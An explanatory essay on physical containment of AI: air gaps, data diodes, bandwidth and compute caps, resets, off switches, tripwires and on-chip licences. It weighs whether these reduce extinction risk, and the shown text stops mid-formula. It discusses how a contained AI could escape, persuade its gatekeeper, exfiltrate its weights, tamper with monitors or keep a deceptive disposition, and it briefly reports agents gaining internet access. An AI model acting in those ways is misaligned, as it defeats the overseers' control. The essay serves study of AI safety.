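# Can physical constraints on AI limit its power over time and make human extinction less likely?

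## What physical containment is and what the claim says

Physical containment of an artificial intelligence means using hardware, wiring, power and buildings to limit what the system can reach, use or move. Examples include a computer with no network connection, a data centre with a fixed number of chips, and a robot arm bolted to the floor behind a fence. Researchers have discussed such measures for decades, mostly as a precaution against AI systems that might act against the people who built them. Some people think these measures are worth having even though each can fail, because they limit an AI's power over time and so make human extinction less likely.

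A mechanical constraint is a single limit of this kind. The best known is the air gap, which means that a machine has no wired or wireless link to outside networks. An off switch is any way for people to stop a running AI system. Cutting the electricity is a physical off switch, but an instruction to the developer is not, because it works only if people and software carry it out.

Software isolation, unlike an air gap, limits an AI through program rules and permissions on a machine that stays physically connected to a network. For example, the rules may let an AI open only the files in one folder while the network cable stays plugged in. A flaw in the rules or a wrong setting can then open a route that the rules were meant to close. An air gap removes the physical connection, so such a flaw can't expose it. Data still have to go in and answers still have to come out, and the person who decides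 what may pass is called the gatekeeper.

Both kinds of barrier differ from alignment, which means giving a system goals that people can accept. Containment is meant to work whatever the system's goals are, so it appeals to people who doubt that anyone can verify those goals. A developer can attempt both alignment and containment.

### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data back to its owner. He was concerned with leaks rather than threats to life. The routes he listed included stored files, the program's effect on the speed of a shared machine, and the bill for the service, which can carry a few bits of information. Forbidding the program to call any other program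 would block every route, provided it keeps no memory between uses, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. Blocking every route by other means might take considerable resources, so he offered a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage, which was to limit how much information the hidden routes could carry.

That is an early argument for an imperfect constraint. It is fairly safe for business data, because a smaller leak plausibly does less harm than a larger one, but nobody has shown that partially containing a dangerous AI reduces harm in the same way. Another of Lampson's points applies readily to AI. He wrote that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program itself.

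Twenty years later, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the idea to machines more intelligent than people, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, who had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people use the results of such machines safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" because he thought a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually give them advice that set it free.

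Attention turned to the gatekeeper, the person who can let a contained AI out, in 2002. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list post, listed two role-played trials in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI and another person played its gatekeeper. The protocol he drew up afterwards requires the gatekeeper to keep talking to the AI for an agreed minimum time and not simply turn away from the terminal. In a reply of 7 July, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules, and that the AI gets out only if the gatekeeper personally sends the message announcing it. The dispute was over whether a "transhuman" mind could take over a human one through text alone. Role-plays between two people are weak evidence about such a mind, whichever way they end, but they do show that the gatekeeper is a weak point that physical constraints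 don't remove.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped boxing and similar measures under the name "capability control" and recommended them as a supplement to work on a system's goals. The name is still used, but it can mislead because most of these measures leave a system's capability unchanged.

### Capability and power

A system's capability is what it could do if it had the means, while its power is what it can actually do, given its capability and the resources, access and machinery it has.

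Suppose an engineer copies an AI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto two identical computers. One computer is in a locked room with a screen, a keyboard and no network. The other has an internet connection, a company email account and permission to order from suppliers. The two copies have the same capabilities, so both can write a convincing order for laboratory equipment, but the connected copy has more power because only it can have the equipment delivered.

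Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the same contrast between identical models in different settings, and they write effective power as a function of several things at once:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

Here **c** stands for cognitive capabilities, *a* for autonomy, *r* for access to resources, *d* for the authority that people have delegated to the system, *k* for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and *η* for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. The paper attaches no scale to any of these and does not assume that more of one always means more risk, so the expression is closer to a checklist than to a formula that anyone could compute. It does show which variables a mechanical constraint affects. An air gap reduces *r* and *k* without changing **c**, while a cap on hardware may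 also lower **c**, because a system with less computation may reason less well.

The copy in the locked room still has some power. If the person at the keyboard believes its answers and acts on them, the system affects the world through that person. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about text-only interfaces in general, and so "contained" cannot mean "without influence" for any system that people use.

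### Four limits on what an AI can do

Four things limit what an AI can bring about: its computing hardware, the data available to it, its means of acting on the world, and its optimization process, which determines what outcome the AI aims for and which ways of getting there it explores.

It is simple to restrict the hardware of a single machine. An engineer can fit a slow processor or very little storage, delete unrecognised data from memory, or split the system's functions across separate modules and wipe each one regularly. A system restricted in this way may be unable to model its surroundings well enough to plan an escape and hide the plan. It may also be unable to do the job its owner wanted. The restriction applies only to that machine, and nobody can currently monitor all the computers in the world.

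Restricting data looks promising for a pocket calculator, which has nothing that connects its numbers and operations with physical objects, but much less promising for current language models. Developers train these models on huge quantities of human writing, including a good deal about engineering and psychology, and anyone who wants a better-informed system can supply more.

AI systems can have progressively greater means of acting on the world. A system that can only display text can influence people. One that controls a robot but has no network connection can also move things, but people can still overpower it, and it cannot interfere with their efforts to organise against it. An internet connection is a much bigger step, because the system could then break into other computers, spread confusion and leave copies of itself behind. A system that also controls factories is limited mainly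 by the technology it can devise, the time it needs to build things, and the chance that someone notices.

The optimization process is more a matter of alignment than of containment. Having a goal does not by itself produce a drive for self-preservation. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without trying to take control of the power grid, and many optimizers stop at the best solution nearby. It is doubtful that this offers much reassurance about capable AI agents, since in 2026 several agents built by OpenAI gained access to the internet during a series of cyberattacks.

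Of the four, the means of acting on the world look the most realistic to limit. Inspectors can watch factories and biological laboratories more easily than software. A system that had to use simple machines to build more complex ones would need time, and a person might catch it at several points along the way. Keeping a system off the internet is difficult but possible where staff follow their procedures, and it matters more than anything else on the list because a connection gives access to so much of the rest. Limits on hardware and data are less promising because they hold only if everyone who could lift them chooses not to. All four limits are stronger together than apart, unless one event or weakness defeats them all at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

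Someone can easily build a computer that cannot escape or destroy the world, for example by leaving it unplugged, but it is hard to make sure that nobody else builds one that can.

### The claim in three parts

The claim about physical constraints contains three statements, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

- constraints lower the power an AI has now;
- constraints slow the growth of its power over the years;
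- constraints lower the probability of human extinction.

Physical constraints lower an AI's present power almost by definition, at least for today's systems. Anyone who denies this has to argue that a system could achieve as much through a keyboard and a gatekeeper as through an open network, which is roughly what Vinge expected of a sufficiently superior mind.

Slower growth does not follow from this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that power had a number, and that a constraint left an AI with a fixed fraction *α* of the power it would otherwise have. If unconstrained power doubles every *T* years, constrained power doubles every *T* years as well. The constrained system reaches any given level later, by

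$$T \log_2 (1/\alpha)$$

years. With an eighth of the power and a doubling every year, the delay is three years. That may be worth a lot, but the rate of growth is unchanged. Slowing the growth itself would take a constraint that tightens as capability rises, or one that cuts off something growth depends on. A cap on chips is the obvious candidate, and even there the relevant quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Better methods can raise effective compute on the same chips.

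The fraction *α* is also unlikely to stay fixed. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that operators may widen a system's role after they deploy it, so they treat the initial restrictions as incomplete evidence about the boundaries that will hold later.

A lasting cut in one system's power might not reduce the risk of extinction, because the danger could come from another system whose owner installed no constraints. The risk also depends on how severe a failure would be. Sienicki and Sienicki define *F* as a hazardous process that involves AI and *Q* as the probability that humanity avoids extinction if *F* occurs. By the multiplication rule, the probability of extinction by that route is *P(F)* × (1 − *Q*). Suppose, for illustration, that the hazardous process has a 10% chance of occurring and a 20% chance of causing extinction if it does. The probability of extinction is then 2%. A constraint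 that halves the 10% lowers this to 1% if the 20% stays the same. But if people come to trust the constraint and give the system more to do within it, the chance of extinction after a failure could rise to 40%, which would bring the result back to 2%. A constraint could also make failures both rarer and milder, and we can't tell from the formula which will happen.

### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

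Human extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* are alive. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but they have lost meaningful influence over the course of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI. It could end in extinction, permanent disempowerment, or recovery.

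This distinction makes extinction harder to argue for, because a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why survivors scattered across the world, who depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, would all die as well. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility among several and suspected that it was not the most frightening.

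In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales divides disempowerment further into three kinds. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build flourishing lives because they lack food, shelter or social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales treats extinction separately, but notes that disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against it, because people who care about humanity's survival make many of today's important decisions. He also concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely great power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. If he is right, this gives some support to the case for containment, since limiting power helps most against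 outcomes that require a great deal of it.

Containment protects much less against people gradually losing influence to AI. Even if every barrier held, people could follow an air-gapped AI's advice for years, until no one remembered how to make decisions without it.

Opponents of the claim raise three objections. Some argue that no barrier will contain a system far more capable than the people who built it. Others argue that partial protection makes the eventual failure worse, because people take larger risks when they trust a barrier. A third group accepts that the barriers might work but expects people to remove them, because an AI with fewer constraints is more useful to its owner and competitors will not wait.

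## Physical containment methods that have been proposed

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) sorts containment methods into three levels by how much they hamper the people who use the AI. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and consists mostly of software isolation. Medium containment makes research more expensive but keeps the cost within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment has to hold against a superintelligent system, so its designers accept almost any loss of usefulness. One of the paper's examples is a data centre in a very inaccessible place.

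The paper presents containment as a way to test and develop a system while people work on its goals, not as a long-term solution. It also predicts that researchers in a competitive field will reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. If that is right, developers are least likely to use the strongest designs.

The methods below act on hardware, on data or on the means of acting on the world.

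### Air gaps and shielded rooms

An air gap mainly limits how a system can act on the world, but it also limits the system's data to what people bring to it. Large models run on many chips at once, so the gap usually has to isolate a whole cluster. Babcock and colleagues anticipated this and describe computers in one data centre that connect to each other but not to the internet. Everything else inside that boundary must also stay off the internet, including the cooling controls and technicians' repair laptops.

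A shielded room has a metal enclosure that stops radio signals from getting in or out. Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals even without a transmitter, and the enclosure blocks these too. Armed forces and test laboratories have used such rooms for decades. Staff have to leave their phones outside, and builders have to fit a filter wherever a power cable passes through the wall. Shielding one room is routine, but a data centre with tens of thousands of chips would be a much larger job.

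An air gap is a fairly small inconvenience in a laboratory. A team testing a new model can sit in the same building, load the test questions from a disk and read the answers on a screen. The air gap becomes a much larger problem when the developer wants to sell the model, because customers elsewhere can't reach it. The model also can't search the web or answer email, which is much of what people want from AI agents.

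Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from interference by the AI. This is a serious weakness if the developer plans to use the test results to decide whether to connect the system later. An air gap also does not limit what the system tells the person using it.

### Narrow and one-way channels

Data have to cross the boundary, but engineers can restrict the direction of travel. A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. In an optical fibre, for instance, the light source can be at one end and the detector at the other, so no signal can return along the same fibre. Such links are ordinary commercial products, and industrial plant operators use them to send readings out without letting commands in.

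A one-way link can carry data either into or out of a contained system. People can load data through an inward link, and the system can't send anything back that way. An outward link lets engineers monitor the system's activity from a distance, but nobody outside can use it to send instructions. Asking a question and receiving an answer requires both directions, so one-way links suit monitoring better than conversation.

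Engineers can also restrict how much data the system sends out. This applies Lampson's fallback of limiting what a leak can carry to the permitted channel as well as the hidden ones. In the heavy version that Babcock and colleagues describe, the system may answer only a small number of yes/no questions, and secure software shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. Ten such answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages. That is too little for the system to persuade anyone to do anything, but also too little for most of the jobs people would want done. For example, the system could indicate whether each of ten proofs was valid, but it couldn't provide a proof.

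A cap on speed is milder. Its main use is to protect the model weights, and simple arithmetic shows how well it does so. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and suppose that each takes up one byte, or eight bits. The whole file is then

$$10^{12} \times 8 = 8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits.}$$

The time needed to copy an AI model over a network link is the model's size divided by the link's speed. A 1-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

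A cap on outgoing bandwidth that lengthens the transfer of a model's weights from 13 minutes to 93 days gives staff plenty of time to notice the steady traffic and disconnect the cable. This matters for containment because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and barriers at the original site have no effect on that copy. The cap works equally well whether a human thief or the AI itself is sending the file, so it appeals to ordinary security teams as well as to people who worry about AI escape. The calculation assumes that the cap covers all the site's outgoing links combined. Transfer time is proportional to the model's size, so a smaller model could be copied out sooner.

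The cap doesn't stop harmful advice. A message of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits, which crosses even the slow link in 8 milliseconds. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in roughly 200 bits per second. If the link were slowed to that speed, copying out the weights would take more than 1,200 years, but the reader would still receive advice as fast as they could read it. Limiting the link's speed also can't separate harmful text from harmless text, since instructions for making a dangerous substance can be as short as gardening tips.

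The cap protects a small internal system well but a popular product much less well, because serving more people takes more bandwidth. By the same estimate, 1 megabit per second is enough for about 5,000 people reading text at once. A service with a million simultaneous readers would need about 200 megabits per second, and at that speed the weights could be copied out in about 11 hours.

### Caps on processors, memory and running time

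A cap on hardware limits how much a system can compute. For example, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte of memory. If each chip has 80 gigabytes, it takes at least 13 chips to hold the model, and an owner with only four can't run it at anything close to its normal speed.

A cap on electricity can serve the same purpose. If each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, a building with a one-megawatt supply can run no more than 1,000 chips, whatever software they run. A timer that cuts the power can cap running time. Together, the two limits cap total computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 1,000 chips would need about 116 days at full speed to reach that threshold. A 30-day timer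 would stop the run at about a quarter of it.

All of this is possible today with ordinary equipment if the owner cooperates. A chip that meters its own computation and enforces a ceiling would depend less on the owner's cooperation, but it does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and places on-chip metering among those that still need research. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains counters for operations and power consumption, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would do little to stop an owner from falsifying the readings.

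A cap on computing power makes a system slower or less capable, and it restricts training more than running. Training a model takes far more computation than running the finished model once, so a building with too little computing power to train a dangerous system may still have enough to run one trained elsewhere.

### Wiping and resetting

Regular wiping limits the data a system can learn from over time. After each run, engineers erase its working memory and restore its storage from a trusted copy. A related measure, which Babcock and colleagues list under medium containment, is to prevent the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. A system that meets the same gatekeeper a hundred times could learn what persuades that person, unless it starts afresh each time and has only one conversation in which to find out.

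Wiping also works well with alarms. Babcock and colleagues note that intrusion detection can stop an AI from keeping its progress toward breaking out. If an attempt sets off an alarm and a reset, the system loses everything it had learned.

Most chatbots come close to this arrangement by default. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, and they retain nothing from a conversation unless the operator stores it. But operators have good reason to store it, because an agent that works on a project for a month needs a record of what it did last week.

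A harsher version is to discard the model and train a new one from the original data, using nothing the old model produced. This is feasible for small systems. Doing it routinely for the largest systems is almost unthinkable, because the companies that build them each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on the work (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

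A reset can't remove a tendency that lies in the model's weights, such as a disposition to deceive users, because engineers restore the same weights every time. Data in any storage that the engineers don't restore also survives the reset, as do any beliefs the gatekeeper formed during the last conversation.

### Withholding machinery and inspecting what people make

One method limits an AI's means of acting on the world by letting it design things while people decide whether to build them. The AI doesn't control any robots and isn't connected to the laboratory's instruments, and staff have to order any chemicals it requests. If a job does need a robot, engineers can bolt the arm to the floor, so that they know to the centimetre what it can reach, and fit the enclosure door with a switch that cuts the power when anyone opens it.

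Human inspectors can add a second check by examining a design before a factory makes it, then comparing the materials that went in with the products that came out. Nuclear inspectors use this kind of accounting, together with site visits, cameras and environmental samples. Ansari considers physical inspection ready for use now, though he notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. His rating covers data centres, chip factories and chip stores, which are large and hard to disguise. It gives less reason for confidence about inspecting a biology laboratory, where a dangerous sample can look just like a harmless one.

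The loss of speed can be severe. If an automated laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a day but its one inspector can review only 50, the laboratory works at 5% of its capacity unless its owner hires 19 more inspectors. A firm that bought the machines for their speed will be tempted to review only a sample of the experiments.

Inspection also assumes that the inspector can tell what a design is for. This is reasonable when the AI knows about as much as the inspector, but doubtful when it knows much more. Inspection also does not stop people from carrying out the system's instructions.

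### Off switches and separate power supplies

An off switch stops the hardware altogether. The simplest is a hand-operated circuit breaker with no network connection. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep the machines running through a power cut, so a switch meant to stop an AI has to disconnect those too.

Separate power supplies make the off switch easier to use. If the AI's chips are on one circuit and the cameras, door locks and monitoring computers are on another, staff can cut power to the chips and still see what is happening. They are also more likely to act early, since they won't be shutting down much of the building.

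A dead man's switch stops the machine unless people keep renewing their permission for it to run. The machine therefore stops if the staff are asleep, distracted or in disagreement, whereas an ordinary switch would leave it running. This is safer if the AI is dangerous but inconvenient otherwise, because one missed renewal halts the work.

A tripwire automatically shuts the system down when it detects something suspicious, without waiting for a person. Babcock and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A technical tripwire reacts to how a program is running, for example when it has modified itself. A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of the system's thoughts or plans, such as signs that it intends to deceive its developers. In 2017 they judged it too early to design semantic tripwires in detail, because that requires knowing how the system represents its plans. They also warned that developers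 might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

An off switch imposes almost no burden until someone uses it. Using it also stops everything that depends on the system, so a shutdown becomes more disruptive as people hand over more of their work. A circuit breaker cuts power only to the machines on its own supply, so it can't stop a copy running elsewhere. Experiments are needed to test whether switches work in practice, including when the AI has some influence over the outcome.

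### Limits built into AI chips

The methods described so far depend on the owner of the machines choosing to install them. Since about 2024, researchers have worked out in some detail how chips could have built-in limits, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that apply wherever the chips end up.

Most of these designs are meant to constrain the owner of the chips rather than the AI, usually to enforce export controls or check compliance with a treaty. Chip security normally protects the user, but O'Gara and colleagues stress that here the user may be the one who tampers with the chip. The mechanisms therefore contain AI only indirectly, by limiting who can gather enough hardware for a dangerous system and for how long. Even so, they are the only methods in this group that could restrict a system whose owner has no interest in containing it.

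Such limits are conceivable because few companies make advanced chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

Ansari sorts mechanisms into four grades of readiness. Some are deployable now. Near-term mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Others require research and development because nobody has a working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear route to construction.

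#### Location checks

A location check estimates where a chip is from how long a signal takes to reach it and return. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because light can't travel farther than that and back in that time. Checks from several servers in different places narrow down the area.

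Congestion and indirect cables slow replies, so a chip on a poor connection may seem farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues list such false alarms as an open problem, along with how accurate the method can be near the borders of countries under export controls.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and it has since become a product. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional software update that would estimate a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

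That software, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available, and Nvidia describes it mainly as a way for data centres to monitor their chips' health. The program on the customer's machines is read-only, so it can't change their configuration. It can verify the identity and integrity of chips only from the two newest generations it supports, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it.

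Location checks can show where a chip is, but they don't stop it from working. A bill before the US Congress would require these checks but would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

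Combining all these methods is also difficult, because a location check over the internet needs a connection and an air gap forbids one. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict among their open questions. Satellite signals might help, but a shielded room would block them unless the antenna stood outside. For an air-gapped site, an inspector's visit is probably more realistic.

#### Licences that expire

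An expiring licence acts on running time. O'Gara and colleagues divide the design into three parts:

- The licence is a short digital message that allows one particular chip to do a set amount of work. A regulator or another licence provider signs it with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting it.
- The meter counts the work. Clock cycles are a good candidate, because they are fairly easy to count and track the number of operations reasonably well.
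- The throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could run at full speed for 30 days on a licence for about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. It would then halt or, in one proposal that Ansari describes, slow to 1% of its normal performance. Because the chip counts its own operations and needs only an occasional new licence, this method could work alongside an air gap much more easily than a location check can.

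Because a chip stops working when its licence runs out, a regulator can shut down machines it doesn't own by withholding renewal, but this is slow. A regulator who decides to stop a system on the second day of a 30-day licence has to wait 28 days if the chip runs continuously, and longer if it sits idle part of the time. Shorter licences let the regulator stop a system sooner, but the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips have to renew licences more often.

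None of this is in use for AI safety. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence before they can use certain features of a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a minimal version for AI chips that would change only the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The design is intended to be deployed within a year, ideally as an update to chips people already own, and it can only turn a chip on or off.

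A stronger version would build the limit into the circuits. Ansari summarises a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential logic. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Space on the chip is therefore no obstacle, but Ansari lists hardware off switches among the mechanisms that still require research and development.

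#### Caps on the links between chips

Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that exchange data over very fast links. Capping the speed of those links is a hardware limit that stops an owner from combining small groups of chips into one large machine.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs, a fixed set and an adjustable cap. With a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles a pod of chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari cites a proposal to limit traffic beyond the pod to less than one gigabyte per second. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a secure identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. It can connect to only a limited number of them, and changing the limit requires authorization from a trusted body such as a regulator. The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large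 clusters fail fairly often, so its designers need a safe way to replace them.

The cap restricts training much more than use. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1.28 terabytes in total, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. A limit of 16 chips per pod would rule out training such a model by the usual methods, but anyone who obtained the trained weights could still run it.

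Chip-level caps have been proposed but not built, and Ansari considers them speculative. He thinks limiting cluster size through the surrounding infrastructure is more feasible in the near term. He found no quantitative work on which speed limit would block the training of the most advanced models without affecting ordinary scientific computing. That limit may keep changing as developers learn to train models over slower links.

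#### How soon these limits could matter

Ansari finds that, across all 20 mechanisms, those people can use today mostly observe, while those that would stop a chip are mostly still proposals. This weakens the claim that physical constraints limit an AI's power, because observation limits power only if someone acts on it.

One estimate he cites is that on-chip limits would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If that growth continued for five and a half years, those runs would be about 2,000 times larger by the time the limits were in place. Manufacturers are meanwhile selling large numbers of chips without such limits, which makes designs that can work on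 existing chips more valuable, despite their modest security.

The other obstacle is tampering, because a chip that enforces a rule against its owner has to withstand someone who can take it apart at leisure. AI chips are also hard to seal in a protective case because they need so much cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". For now, an air gap or a circuit breaker operated by a willing owner is a much more mature constraint than anything inside a chip.

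| Method | Factor limited | Maturity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Means of acting; data | In use | Advice to people; integrity of tests |
| Shielded room | Means of acting | In use for single rooms | Whatever people carry or read out |
| One-way link | Means of acting or data, depending on direction | Product | No use for question and answer |
| Cap on link speed | Means of acting, especially copying the weights | Possible with ordinary equipment | Harmful advice in a few lines of text |
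| Yes/no answers only | Means of acting | On paper | Too little output for most work |
| Caps on chips, memory, power and time | Hardware | Possible with ordinary equipment; on-chip metering on paper | Running a model that someone trained elsewhere |
| Wiping and resetting | Data | Possible with ordinary equipment | Tendencies in the weights |
| Withholding machinery; inspection | Means of acting | In use | People who carry out instructions; designs that inspectors don't understand |
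| Off switch with separate power | Hardware | Product | Copies on other machines |
| Location checks | Hardware, through who holds it | Product | Cannot stop a chip; conflict with air gaps |
| Expiring licences | Hardware, through running time | On paper for AI chips; related commercial product | Chips already sold; delay before expiry |
| Caps on links between chips | Hardware, mainly for training | On paper | Running a finished model |

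## The view that imperfect constraints still lower the risk

Most people who favour physical containment accept that every method leaves gaps. They argue that an AI would need money, equipment, energy and access to harm the whole world, and that people can withhold these even as AI systems become more capable. Few writers make the full case that physical constraints lower the risk of extinction, so the strongest version combines arguments from several writers, some of whom doubt that AI is likely to end humanity.

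### Why intelligence needs resources

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average person in the United States today. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the average person can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up. Grace infers that an AI's power would also depend on how much society allows it to do, including whether anyone employs it, pays it or listens to it, and people may choose not to allow it much.

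Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So there is little reason to expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person to make better weapons than an organisation of that size. One weakness of this comparison is that an owner can run many copies of an AI, and Grace accepts that a large group of them might achieve a great deal. But the copies would supply only the thinking, and would still lack plants like those that enriched the project's uranium. Each copy also needs chips to run on, so a cap on hardware limits how many there can be.

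Biological weapons are a more current example. An attacker with an AI's instructions still has to buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether the plan came from an AI or a person.

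In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are much less hopeful about keeping AI itself scarce. Controls on nuclear weapons had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. If they are right, withholding resources at laboratories and factories is more promising than trying to stop people from obtaining models.

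Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the argument in a more general form a year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). There they also separate capability from power, and argue that power is what matters and that "intelligence" is too vague a term to help. They think a loss of control would take two steps. Growing capability would have to give AI systems more power, and that power would then have to escape human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can block the first step, so they work on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment and prefer to block the first step.

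The essay's tools come from older branches of engineering. "Least privilege" means giving a system only the access its task requires. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops operations when a measurement passes a limit. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators added circuit breakers to stock trading. Many of the tools are software or organisational rules, but these three have physical versions. An engineer can leave laboratory instruments unconnected to the AI, fit a valve that springs shut when the power fails, and set a breaker to cut power to the chips above a certain load.

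Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they don't expect AI systems to become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI's help. They describe this forecast as a median outcome, not a certainty. If it is wrong, their argument gives much less support for containing the systems people fear most. They also leave out military AI, the area where governments may be most willing to give an AI access to dangerous machinery.

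### How much power a takeover would require

Bales assumes that AI systems acquire substantial power and asks whether this would disempower humans. He concludes that it would not necessarily do so, because "power" has two meanings. *Power over* someone is the ability to make that person do things they otherwise wouldn't. *Power to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more influential, and the patients gain too.

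An AI that gained power to do things could still disempower people, either by taking scarce resources they need or by using its resources to control them. Bales thinks the most radical outcomes are plausible mainly for systems with "broadly scoped" goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. For example, a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might have a use for all of the world's energy, while one whose goal is to give advice on a single stock trade within the next minute has no use for most of it.

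Bales ends with a list of claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Three concern how AI systems would come to hold so much power: that they will be much more capable than people at a range of tasks, that they will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of power. Bales doesn't assess containment himself, but physical constraints could help with the second and third. A cap on hardware limits how many systems can run, and withholding machinery limits how much power people hand over. Physical constraints do little about the first.

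His argument is about disempowerment, though, and a constraint that keeps an AI from ruling the world would not necessarily keep it from causing extinction, which might take less power. An AI would need lasting control over people or over most of their resources to govern a civilisation for centuries, but it might need to act only once to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an AI need not stay active throughout a disaster, since a single action could start failures that spread through interdependent systems. They add that anyone who proposes such a disaster has to explain how it would spread and which barriers would have to fail.

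### A catastrophe that needs several failures

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to trace how smaller failures combine into a large one, for example in a nuclear power plant. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and seizes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen:

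- it is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself;
- people build an AI that can start this process;
- containment fails;
- people fail to give the AI safe goals;
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Because the catastrophe needs all six, people can prevent it by blocking any one of them. Let *R* be the probability that the five conditions other than containment failure hold, and *f* the probability that containment fails when they do. Then

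$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = R \times f$$

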